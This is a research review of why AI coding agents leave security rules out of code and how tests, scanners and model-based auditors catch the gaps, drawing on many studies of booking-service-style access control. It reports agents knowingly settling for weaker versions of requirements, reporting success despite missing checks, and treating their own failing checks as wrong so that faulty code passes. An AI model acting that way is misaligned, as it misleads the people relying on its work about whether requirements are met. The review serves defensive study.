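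The feedback that a coding agent works from also fails to show that a rule is missing. The code still compiles and passes its functional tests. Security scanners mostly search for known dangerous patterns, and missing code may not match any of them. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model to simplify a program and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The program still wrote its database commands in the safe form, so two scanners reported no new problem. In another case, a request for an administrator shortcut produced a route around the permission checks, and the scanner again reported no problem.

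An agent that relies on these signals gets the same result whether the rule is present or not, and it reports success either way.

### Too many rules at once

Even a very reliable tool will often miss something in a long specification. Suppose the specification has 50 rules and the tool implements each one correctly 99% of the time. If the rules succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is

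**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61**

About two programs in five would lack at least one rule, even though scoring each rule separately would give a result of 99%. If the tool implemented each rule 99.9% of the time, the chance of a complete program would rise to 95%.

Independence is only an approximation, because rules often depend on the same code. In the booking service, the rules about who may view, change and cancel a booking all require the program to record who owns it. If the tool omits this record, all three rules fail. The average stays at half a missing rule per program, but the missing rules are concentrated in fewer programs, so more than 61% of programs are complete. With 99% reliability per rule, the share of complete programs could be anywhere from 50%, if no two rules ever failed in the same program, to 99%, if they all failed together.

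Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the effect on text. She asked 15 models to write short pieces under one to 12 rules, for example an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e". Ordinary code then checked each rule. The average pass rate for a single rule followed a simple formula, where *k* is the number of rules in the prompt:

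**pass rate per rule = 72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹**

With eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time but kept all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction-following breaks down beyond five or six simultaneous rules, though that describes only the best models. The chance of keeping every rule first fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

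Rules failed nearly independently of each other, with an average correlation of 0.067 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature of the text, so a wrong number of sentences broke every rule that relied on the sentence count.

Multiplying average compliance rates can be misleading. If every model had followed each rule 41% of the time, they would have followed all eight in 0.08% of texts, not 5.7%. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. A model that follows each rule 80% of the time will follow all eight in 17% of texts, and a few such models raise the overall rate.

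Asking the models to plan first made no difference. A second pass to check and revise the text raised the share of fully correct answers by 0 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

The limit of five or six rules probably doesn't apply to code. A ban on a letter restricts every word of an essay, whereas a coding agent can implement one rule, test it and move on to the next. The agents that Li and colleagues tested implemented nearly all the security rules on a prepared list, which is far better than these results would predict. But the chances of following each rule still multiply, because a specification is only fully implemented if every rule in it is.

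*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured whether programs worked, not whether they followed the rules in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, solved 82.9% of problems with one extra demand in the prompt and 73.2% with a combination of three. These are the highest score for a single demand and the lowest for a combination, so the gap between them overstates the usual effect.

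### Long sessions

A tool may follow a rule at the start of a session but stop following it later. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that this happens mainly to prohibitions. The paper calls these "omission constraints", because the model has to leave something out, and calls positive instructions "commission constraints".

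Gamage put 12 models through a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, each model read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers, five of them prohibitions. Gamage then requested a long report at one of six later points in the session and used ordinary code to check it against the rules. For the four models with results for individual rules, the figures below show how often they avoided bullet points and how often they included an incident number, both of which the file required.

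| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
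| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B, incident number | 37% | 83% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compliance with the prohibition fell steadily in two models, unevenly in a third and not at all in Gemma. Most of the evidence comes from this one rule. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher in all four models. Not every positive instruction persisted either. Qwen ended its answers with a required tag only 23% to 47% of the time. The results therefore support only the claim that some models gradually stop following some prohibitions, which is narrower than the paper's title.

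According to Gamage, the rules get less of the model's attention as more text follows them. Consistent with this, adding 20 long tool descriptions to the session cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 60% to 10%, and the amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns did. The model may also be imitating its earlier answers. Each answer that contains the incident number is an example for the next one, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing visible to copy. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

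Gamage regards the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules such as "never reveal credentials", but he did not test any security rules. The analogy is also weaker for code than for conversation. The rule "A user may not cancel another user's booking" restricts users, but it requires the coding tool to add a check. "Never write passwords to the log" would be a closer match because it restricts what the tool itself writes.

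McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found that a coding agent also became less likely to follow a positive instruction as it wrote more code. The study covered 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rules file told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect, and neither did contradicting the rule in a second file. But with each additional function the agent wrote, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6%. At a steady rate, that would take compliance from 90% on the first function to about 80% on the fifteenth, though much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and its shape varied from task to task. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

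Sometimes the agent never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four coding agents followed open-source projects' rules about AI contributions. In one group of 347 runs, the agents opened the file containing the policy in only 12. Quoting the rule on disclosing AI use raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%. The agents never followed a rule that required them to hand the work over to a person, even when reminded of it.

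### A demanding main task

AI models can also drop a rule when the same prompt gives them a hard problem to solve. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three older models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) a writing task with one formatting rule, then added other work to the prompt. The models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time without the extra work, but only 67% to 72% of the time with five maths problems added.

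In another version, the prompt stated the rule under a prominent heading and reminded the model at the end to follow it. When the prompt included five maths problems, compliance rose to between 93% and 100%, higher than without any added work. The reminder may not explain the whole increase, because this version also dropped the original writing task, which left the models with less to do.

Mittal's results on prohibitions differ from Gamage's. Compliance with bans on commas and certain words barely fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell most. DeepSeek's compliance with an instruction to finish with an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points after a single maths problem, though there were only six prompts of each type. Part of the disagreement may arise because Mittal tested single answers, while Gamage's sessions ran for up to 25 turns. The choice of rule also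 matters, since compliance with a ban on the word "however" stayed high in Gamage's sessions too.

This experiment did not involve writing code. An agent working on a difficult bug could plausibly neglect an access rule from the start of its instructions, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Settling for a weaker rule

In the cases so far, the tool seems to lose track of the rule, but Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that mention the rule in their reasoning, work out how to satisfy it and then do something else. They call this specification satisficing, after an economist's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

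In one example, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a function that repairs a record's failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that were already correct. The agent first proposed applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. It then switched to a design that could also overwrite correct fields, which it called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 hidden tests.

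Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types:

- The requirement can be read in another way.
- Some of the situations it covers will never arise.
- A weaker version is good enough.
- It conflicts with another requirement.

The second reason could apply to the booking service. An agent might skip the ownership check because customers see only their own bookings on the web page and so should never ask to cancel someone else's.

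Asking the agent to look for its own mistakes does little here, because by its own reasoning it has made none. Just before the agent writes code, Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, instead sends it a request to identify where the task description might need revising. The request appears to come from the project's maintainers, and the agent responds by listing the requirements it plans to handle differently. SATISFIX then tells the agent that the description will stay as it is and has it check each of those choices against the description.

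A method that used an advisory role raised the share of 113 programming tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna solved from 44.3% to 50.2%. Three existing self-correction methods reached at most 46.2%. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the advisory role and asked directly, although that comparison rests on a single run and a difference of about seven tasks. The tasks were general programming, and the published example contains no security requirement.

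### Repeated repair

A coding agent usually revises its first version, and a revision can remove a rule that an earlier version enforced. Security checks provide direct evidence for this explanation, but not for the previous ones.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) tracked programs as a model revised them over ten rounds. Even when the prompts focused on security, only 27% of the rounds brought a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds often introduced subtler flaws.

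*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) looked for the same effect in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as storage and networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both now old, wrote configurations for 458 scenarios. A scanner checked each version against a published security standard, and the model was shown the failures and tried again, up to five times. The prompts asked for encryption, logging and restricted access, so when a protection was lost, the model had usually been told to include it.

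The study counts a regression when a check passes in one version and fails in the next. How often that happened depends on how one treats a check that covers several resources. Suppose two storage areas are encrypted and a repair removes encryption from one. This is a regression under the broad count but not under the strict count, because the check still passes for the other area.

| | Broad count | Strict count |
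|---|---|---|
| Complete runs with a regression | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Repair rounds with a regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |

Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure and describe most of the difference between it and the broad count as a measurement artifact. But the strict figure can miss a real loss, such as a storage area left unencrypted while its neighbour is still encrypted. The broad count can include a resource that was failing all along, so the true rate probably lies between the two. The per-round figures are also more informative about repair, because many runs had no pair of versions to compare.

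In 79% of the rounds with a regression under the broad count, the model had restructured the configuration by adding, removing or renaming whole resources. Those rounds changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 in the others. Repair still helped overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.1% after three repairs and then levelled off, so the researchers suggest stopping at three. Later repairs also reversed 37% of the regressions.

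Chen and colleagues tested longer sequences of changes, with ten rounds each, on 24 small programs in Python and Java. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. Even when every request was to improve security, 28.6% did. Newer models did better on a narrower count of serious flaws, with 10.5% of sequences getting worse for GPT-5-Nano and 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

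Those counts come from a scanner, which cannot see most deleted checks. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after the changes for security losses outside the scanner's rules. They also compared several ways of protecting code that GPT-5-Nano was changing:

| Protection | Sequences with a hidden security loss |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
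| Reject changes with new scanner findings | 20.8% |
| Reject changes that fail the tests | 22.9% |
| Reject both | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 2.1% |

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the researchers' own system, treats the existing security code as something that a change may not remove:

1. One agent searches the program for security-critical parts, such as permission checks and functions that validate input, and records them as "anchors".
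2. A second agent makes the requested change and has to keep the anchors.
3. A gate accepts the change only if the tests pass, the scanner finds nothing new, the change is not too large and the important anchors are still there.
4. If the gate rejects the change, the reason goes into the next attempt. After too many failures, the old version stays.

Chen and colleagues suggest that scanning made matters worse because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted bolder rewrites. This explanation is speculative. With 96 sequences per model, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% would be from 12 sequences to 20, a difference that chance could produce. The drop to 2.1%, or two sequences, is harder to attribute to chance, but the system completed only 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without protection.

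The programs had at most 392 lines, and a model rather than a person judged the hidden losses. The method itself can also protect only checks that already exist, so if the first version of the booking service lacks the ownership rule, there is nothing to anchor.

### Building on earlier mistakes

When an agent handles a series of requests, it starts each one from the code left by the last. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this on the histories of 140 Python projects. They built 280 chains of 20 requests and gave them to ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hidden tests ran after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

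On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests, but the final program passed every test in only 51% of chains. Much of this gap arises because small failure rates compound over a chain of requests, as they do over a long list of rules. If each request succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the experiment, 39% of chains had no missed requests or broken tests.

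The better evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes comes from giving agents the same request with different starting code. After an undetected mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started from the developers' code. When their earlier work had passed the hidden tests, the gap was at most four points.

Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a miss. Reviewing finished code did not help much either, because the models correctly judged whether an implementation worked 53% of the time, little better than chance. One outside message that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

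Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a similar result with shorter chains of three tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own changes than when building on the developers'. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. In these two studies, the main harm came from mistakes that nobody caught, although agent-written code also becomes messier with time, as *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found in 77% of its runs.

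Neither study tested security rules, and a missing access check would behave differently from an ordinary bug. Later requests fail when they rely on broken code, but a booking function without an ownership check still works when other code builds on it. The omission is more likely to be copied into new code. Sun and colleagues found that agents reproduced flaws much more often when similar code in the project was unsafe. If the existing function for cancelling bookings lacks an ownership check, an agent that uses it as a model for a new function for changing bookings could leave the check out again.

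## Can tests and code review find a rule that was never implemented?

A missing rule produces no error, so someone has to look for it. They can run the program and try the things it should block, or read the code and look for where it enforces each rule.

Tests and code review both find missing rules but overlook many. In a 2026 benchmark, the best coding agents wrote reliable checks for 63% of requirements. A system that examined web applications one piece at a time found 19 of 30 known access-control flaws, while two widely used scanners found none.

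### From a requirement to a test

Most tests start from the code and check that it does what its developers intended. A conformance test starts from the specification, so it can reveal that a whole rule is absent. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *iPanda*, divide the work into five steps, shown here with the rule that a user may cancel only their own booking:

1. Extract the requirement from the text. If anyone but the owner tries to cancel a booking, the program must refuse.
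2. Design a test case. Ana has a booking and Ben has an account. Ben logs in and tries to cancel Ana's booking. The program should refuse, and the booking should still exist afterwards.
3. Write a test program that carries out these steps on the software.
4. Run it.
5. Work out whether a failure means that the software breaks the rule or that the test contains a mistake.

The expected result has two parts because a program could show Ben an error message and still cancel the booking. The expected result should also require no more than the rule does. The rule doesn't specify the wording of the refusal, so a test that requires one particular message will fail some correct programs.

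A route in a web application is an address where the program accepts a particular kind of request. Testing an invariant requires a test on every route that could break it, and even then the tests cover only some of the possible requests. vinext passed more than 1,700 tests while missing rules that none of them checked.

### Requirements that a test cannot confirm

In June 2020, people who work on internet standards discussed whether every MUST could have its own test. Masinter's *Table of conformance requirements* (2020), an email from that discussion, includes a reply by Carsten Bormann. He joked that he would love to see the test for this rule in RFC 4120, the standard for the Kerberos login system: "Principals MUST keep their secret keys secret". Principals are the users and services that log in.

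An outside test can check only how a program responds. A program that copies its key to an unprotected file may respond to every request exactly as one that keeps the key protected. A test can check for a particular leak, such as the key appearing in a log, but it can't rule out all the others. Rules about randomness are hard to test for the same reason. A test will detect a program that uses the same "random" value every time, but it may not detect one whose next value an attacker could predict.

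Other requirements are testable but hard to extract. In the same discussion, Christian Huitema pointed to a sentence in the draft standard for QUIC, a transport protocol. It says an application MUST be able to perform certain operations, which are given in a list after the sentence. A tool that extracts only the sentence misses which operations are required.

Robert Sparks had been producing lists of such sentences for about 20 years. He found the lists most useful for spotting meaningless, duplicate or contradictory uses of the keywords. They did not help people create test suites, because testers needed far more context than the sentence provided and often disagreed about what that context was. Bormann added that standards often phrase most of their requirements as statements of fact, without any keyword.

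### Generating conformance tests automatically

iPanda, the system that Sun and colleagues built, relies on keywords but keeps some of the context. It extracts every paragraph that contains a word such as MUST, and a model turns the paragraph into a test case. The model then writes a test program for a particular software library, runs it and repairs it, with a default limit of six rounds.

In 32 standards related to CoAP, a protocol for small connected devices, subsections containing at least one keyword made up 87.5% of the text. This probably overstates the share of requirements iPanda finds, because one keyword is enough for a whole subsection to count, even if the rest of it states requirements in other words.

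Using GPT-4o, now an old model, iPanda turned 81.0% of 231 CoAP test cases into programs that ran and confirmed the required behaviour. When the same model had to write each program in one step, the figure was 17.3%. On 62 test cases for RSocket, a protocol with fewer public code examples, iPanda scored 38.7% and the one-step method scored 11.3%.

These figures don't measure how well iPanda finds missing rules, because a test that never ran lowers the score just as a test that exposed a real violation does. Most of the CoAP failures concerned a single standard that the library had not implemented. Those failures were correct results in a sense, but the researchers did not remove individual rules from a working library to test whether iPanda would detect the omissions. People also had to review its reports to separate violations from mistakes in the tests.

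### Checks that are right about both good and bad code

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could detect a broken requirement. Its benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 general-purpose Python projects. In each task, an agent receives one requirement in plain language, the project's code and a reference implementation. The agent writes checks and the inputs to run them on.

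The researchers then ran the checks on a correct program, a program that broke the requirement, and alternatives that differed only in ways the requirement allowed. They called the checks faithful if the checks rejected only the program that broke the requirement.

One requirement in the benchmark, from the astronomy package astropy, is that a function must raise an error unless its input is of a permitted kind. The broken version wrongly accepts numbers as well. This resembles a missing security rule because the program fails to reject input that it should. In every broken program in the benchmark, including this one, the project's own tests missed the fault, so the tasks are harder than finding an average bug.

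| Agent | Rejected the broken program | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

The agents missed the violation in 18% to 35% of tasks. Either their inputs never triggered the fault, or their checks accepted the faulty result. To separate these causes, Zhong and colleagues reran the checks with inputs known to expose the fault. This corrected about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses and half of GLM-5.3's, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. More inputs alone would therefore leave most of the last two models' misses uncorrected. In the booking service, a test could have Ben try to cancel Ana's booking and still miss the flaw if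 it checked only that the program sent a reply.

The checks raised false alarms in 15% to 27% of tasks, rejecting a correct program because they enforced a condition that was not in the requirement. These false alarms accounted for 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. They can also harm security indirectly, since an agent might respond by changing correct code or weakening the check.

Models created the broken programs and confirmed that they violated the requirement, which could have introduced errors. But two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the models' decisions 98% of the time.

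### When one model writes the code and its tests

Coding agents often write tests for code they have just written. Zhong and colleagues created a similar situation by repeating 100 of the tasks with the broken program as the reference, while still instructing the agents to follow the specification.

| Agent | Rejected the broken program: correct reference | Broken reference | Faithful: correct reference | Broken reference |
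|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 67% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 68% | 39% |

When their checks rejected the program they had received, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong, so their final checks often accepted the faulty program. The other two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, usually treated the program as wrong. They still detected most faults, but their checks also rejected the correct program in 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

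*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found the same danger when one model writes both the code and the tests. Faults in the code reappeared in the tests, so the tests passed. Fault detection was only 14% when the model wrote the tests after faulty code, much lower than when it generated them independently.

A model that writes tests without seeing the code can still miss its own mistakes, because it can misread the specification the same way twice. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran each model's suites on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request. Claude Fable 5's suites failed only 13% of these programs, while GLM-5.2's failed 84%. These estimates are rough because few projects had a wrong program to test, and the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 1% to 29%. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56%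 of the suites passed a correct program written by people.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how such a misreading gets through a model's own tests in *VerifierBench*. They asked 19 models to write checkers that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task correctly. In one task, an agent could leave out an optional value, and the documentation said which default would then apply. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checker that treated the missing value as empty. Every correct example the model used to test its checker included the value, so the tests passed and the mistake remained.

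GPT-6 Astra made a similar error in a task about repairing a web framework. Its checker rejected any repair that changed a file with a certain name, although the task allowed such changes. The model tested the checker on an example repair that changed a different file, so the test missed the error. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing and point out that more examples of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

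Both checkers were too strict, whereas a program with a missing rule is too permissive. Either mistake can stay hidden if the code and its tests share the same misreading of a rule. This could happen in the access-policy pipeline, where the tests came from the model's own reading of each rule.

Many of the checkers in this benchmark rejected every solution, good or bad. These checkers produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the records analysed. A program that refuses everything would likewise pass any number of negative tests, so a security test suite also needs functional tests.

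Using a different model to write the tests, as Mostofa and colleagues did for access policies, makes a shared misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why scanners overlook missing permissions

Code scanners can find some flaws without running the program. Many use a list of places where user input enters a program and a list of dangerous operations, such as database commands. They trace the flow of data and report any path on which input reaches a dangerous operation without being made safe first. This works well for injection flaws because the rule is the same in every application.

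The correct permissions depend on the application. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that returns any invoice to any logged-in user. This is wrong if each invoice belongs to one account, but right if the invoices are shared documents. The wrong case has no unsafe data flow that the right one lacks, so a data-flow rule can't tell them apart.

The ownership check might also be somewhere else, such as in code that runs before the function. To show that a check is missing, a tool has to rule out every place where it could be.

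Some scanners have authorization rules that look for the standard permission markers of popular frameworks. A marker shows that the code performs a check, but not that it is the check the application needs.

### Reading an application one route at a time

ABSENTIA, the system that Duarte and colleagues built, has a model work out the rules from the application's own code:

1. AI agents learn how the application defines its routes. Ordinary code then uses their findings to build a map of the routes, with the functions, permission checks and database operations behind each one.
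2. For each route, an agent lists the properties that the route should guarantee, for example that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it.
3. The agent looks for the code that enforces each property and tries to describe a request that the program would accept but the property forbids.
4. If it succeeds, it reports the route for a person to review.

The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. To check that a tool had recognised the flaw itself, they also ran it on the repaired version, where it should no longer report the flaw.

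| Tool | Flaws found | Flaws found and no longer reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Semgrep | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| AI agent without the map | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

CodeQL and Semgrep are widely used scanners. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the vulnerable versions, none of which identified the flaw in question.

The agent without the map used the same model as ABSENTIA, MiniMax-2.5. It could take up to 200 steps per application but stopped after 59 on average, usually because it declared the audit finished. Half of the applications had at least 220 routes, so it probably never looked at many of them. Assigning each route to a separate agent raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. Listing properties and trying to break them added only one more flaw, but it cut the average number of reports per application from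 119 to 77.

Someone still has to read those 77 reports, because about half or more may be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51% of a sample correct, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were in routes missing from its map, and in the other eight cases an agent read the right route but did not report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but that difference could be due to chance. Results also varied between runs. On eight smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% were found in all five runs. A run cost $44 for the median application and up to $316 for the largest.

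An agent can also infer a rule from code only when some of the code follows it. If most routes in the booking service check who owns a booking, the agent can reasonably conclude that the remaining routes should too. When no route has the check, the agent has to guess the rule from names and general knowledge, much as the tool that wrote the code did.

### Letting a model propose and a program decide

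An AI reviewer can also mistake a useless check for a real one. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that checked whether a user had permission to delete a stored item, but listed whoever made the request as the item's owner. The code was missing the rule that the owner's identity must come from the stored item. When the researchers asked a model to find authorization flaws in this code, it reported none.

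Their system, FLINT, doesn't let the model make the final decision:

1. For each route, the model lists the stored objects that a request can reach and the lines of code that it believes restrict access to them.
2. A checker, which is an ordinary program, traces where the values in those lines come from, such as the logged-in user, the request or the database.
3. The checker clears an access only if it can verify a check that concerns this user and this object, is strong enough, and comes before the access on every path.
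4. If it can't, it tells the model what is lacking. The model may point to more code, which the checker verifies in the same way.

The model can therefore flag an access as possibly unprotected, but it can't clear one by itself. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the checker 2,926 false claims about which lines protected an access. None of the claims caused the checker to mark an access known to be unprotected as protected.

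They also compared FLINT with other methods on 69 pairs of code. Each pair shows a route before and after its developers fixed an access-control flaw. Every method in the table except the two scanners used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | Reported the vulnerable version | Reported the repaired version | Told the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
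| Model asked directly | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

Verification helped a great deal when the model saw only part of the code. But the two coding agents, which had no checker but could search the whole project, did better than FLINT. FLINT often continued to report repaired code because it could not verify the new check. The researchers developed FLINT while running it on these pairs, so its results may be worse on unfamiliar code. FLINT did better than both agents on a separate set of 41 flaws, reporting the right access in 28 cases, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex.

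These agents did far better than the unguided agent in the ABSENTIA experiment, which found 3 of the 30 flaws. The two experiments used different models, but their tasks also differed. FLINT told each agent which route to examine, while the unguided agent had to choose for itself. ABSENTIA's results suggest that telling an agent where to look matters a lot, since the number of flaws found rose from 3 to 18 with guidance.

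FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each one with a working attack on their own copy of the application. The code had no check in 40 cases and checked the wrong object in another 41, so a search for routes without any check would have missed most of the flaws.

On whole applications, FLINT produces too many reports for a developer to treat them all as urgent. It reported a definite problem in 385 of 786 request handlers, the functions that respond to requests. The researchers read 24 of its highest-ranked reports and judged eight to be real or plausible flaws, seven to have little impact and nine to be wrong. The checker also verifies only the accesses that the model lists, so it misses any that the model leaves out.

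### Comparing code with a written standard

ABSENTIA and FLINT have to infer what an application should permit, but a protocol standard states many of its rules. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*, used this to build RFCAudit, also called RFCScan, which compares a program with its RFC:

1. A model writes a short summary of every function, file and folder in the program.
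2. The system divides the RFC into sections, and the model uses the summaries to find the functions that should implement each section.
3. The model compares the section with those functions, and fetches related code if it needs more context.
4. Before reporting a bug, the model reviews its own reasoning.

RFCAudit used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine six protocols in two widely used networking packages. It produced 83 reports, and the researchers judged 81.9% correct. Merging duplicates left 47 bugs, 40 of them new. Developers had confirmed or fixed 20 by publication. About half of the 47 were things missing from the code, such as a check on the format of authentication data or the rejection of a duplicate registration.

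GitHub Copilot with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the same sections of the standards and found 37 bugs, but only 36.3% of its reports were correct. Most of RFCAudit's advantage in accuracy came from its later steps. Its share of correct reports fell to 35.7% without the final review and to 44.7% without the ability to fetch more code. Checking one protocol cost about $5 and took 81 minutes on average.

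RFCAudit's reports were more accurate than ABSENTIA's, perhaps because RFCAudit had a text to compare the code with. The programs it checked were also much smaller, at 5,200 to 17,300 lines compared with a median of 151,000 for ABSENTIA, and the bugs were of different kinds. Zheng and colleagues could not say what share of the programs' bugs RFCAudit found, because nobody knows how many there are.

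### What tests and code reading can find together

None of these studies combined conformance tests and code reading on the same programs. Their separate results suggest that each method would catch some of what the other misses.

| Problem | Tests based on the specification | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| One route lacks a written rule | Can find it if a test uses that route | Can find it if the reader examines every route |
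| A check concerns the wrong object | Can find it with the right users and objects | May mistake it for a valid check |
| The program leaks a secret | Can find only the leaks they look for | Can follow where the secret goes |
| Nobody wrote the rule down | Have nothing to test | Can find it only if other code suggests the rule |

The evidence favours writing tests from the specification before seeing the code, preferably with a different model or a person writing them. It also favours running each test on both a correct program and a broken one, as Li and colleagues did with their attacks, to confirm that its result depends on the rule being tested.

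For code reading, the evidence favours examining each route separately over asking an agent for a general security review. If a written standard exists, the code can similarly be compared with it section by section. In either case, a person has to confirm the findings, because many are wrong. People can overlook a missing rule too, as Cloudflare's engineers did with the redirect check in their OAuth library.

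Even together, these methods would miss some rules. A route can be absent from ABSENTIA's map and also have no test. Faults like vinext's mixing of simultaneous requests appear only under particular timing, which none of these experiments focused on. The hardest case is a rule missing from both the specification and the code, such as which manager may cancel bookings on which tennis court. Anyone writing tests or reading the code would have to guess the rule or ask the people who run the business.

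## Does stating the security requirements close the gap?

Many of the flaws described so far involve rules that nobody gave the AI coding tool, so the obvious remedy is to write those rules down. Researchers have tried this with prompts ranging from a single sentence to a detailed security model of one application. The code usually became more secure, but flaws remained in every experiment, and some of the stricter programs failed their functional tests.

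### From a reminder to a named weakness

The BaxBench leaderboard has results for two security reminders as well as the baseline prompt. The generic reminder tells the model to follow security best practices. The "oracle" reminder names the weaknesses that the benchmark's attacks will target and tells the model to avoid them. Real developers rarely have this information, so the *BaxBench* researchers use the oracle reminder only to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. Farinha quotes these results for Claude Opus 4.5, read in October 2026:

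| Prompt | Working applications | Working and secure | Share of working applications that attacks broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

The generic reminder produced most of the improvement in the combined score. The oracle reminder prevented more attacks, but fewer of the applications worked, so the combined score rose by only another 2.5 percentage points. In the original 2025 tests on older models, the generic reminder helped only reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

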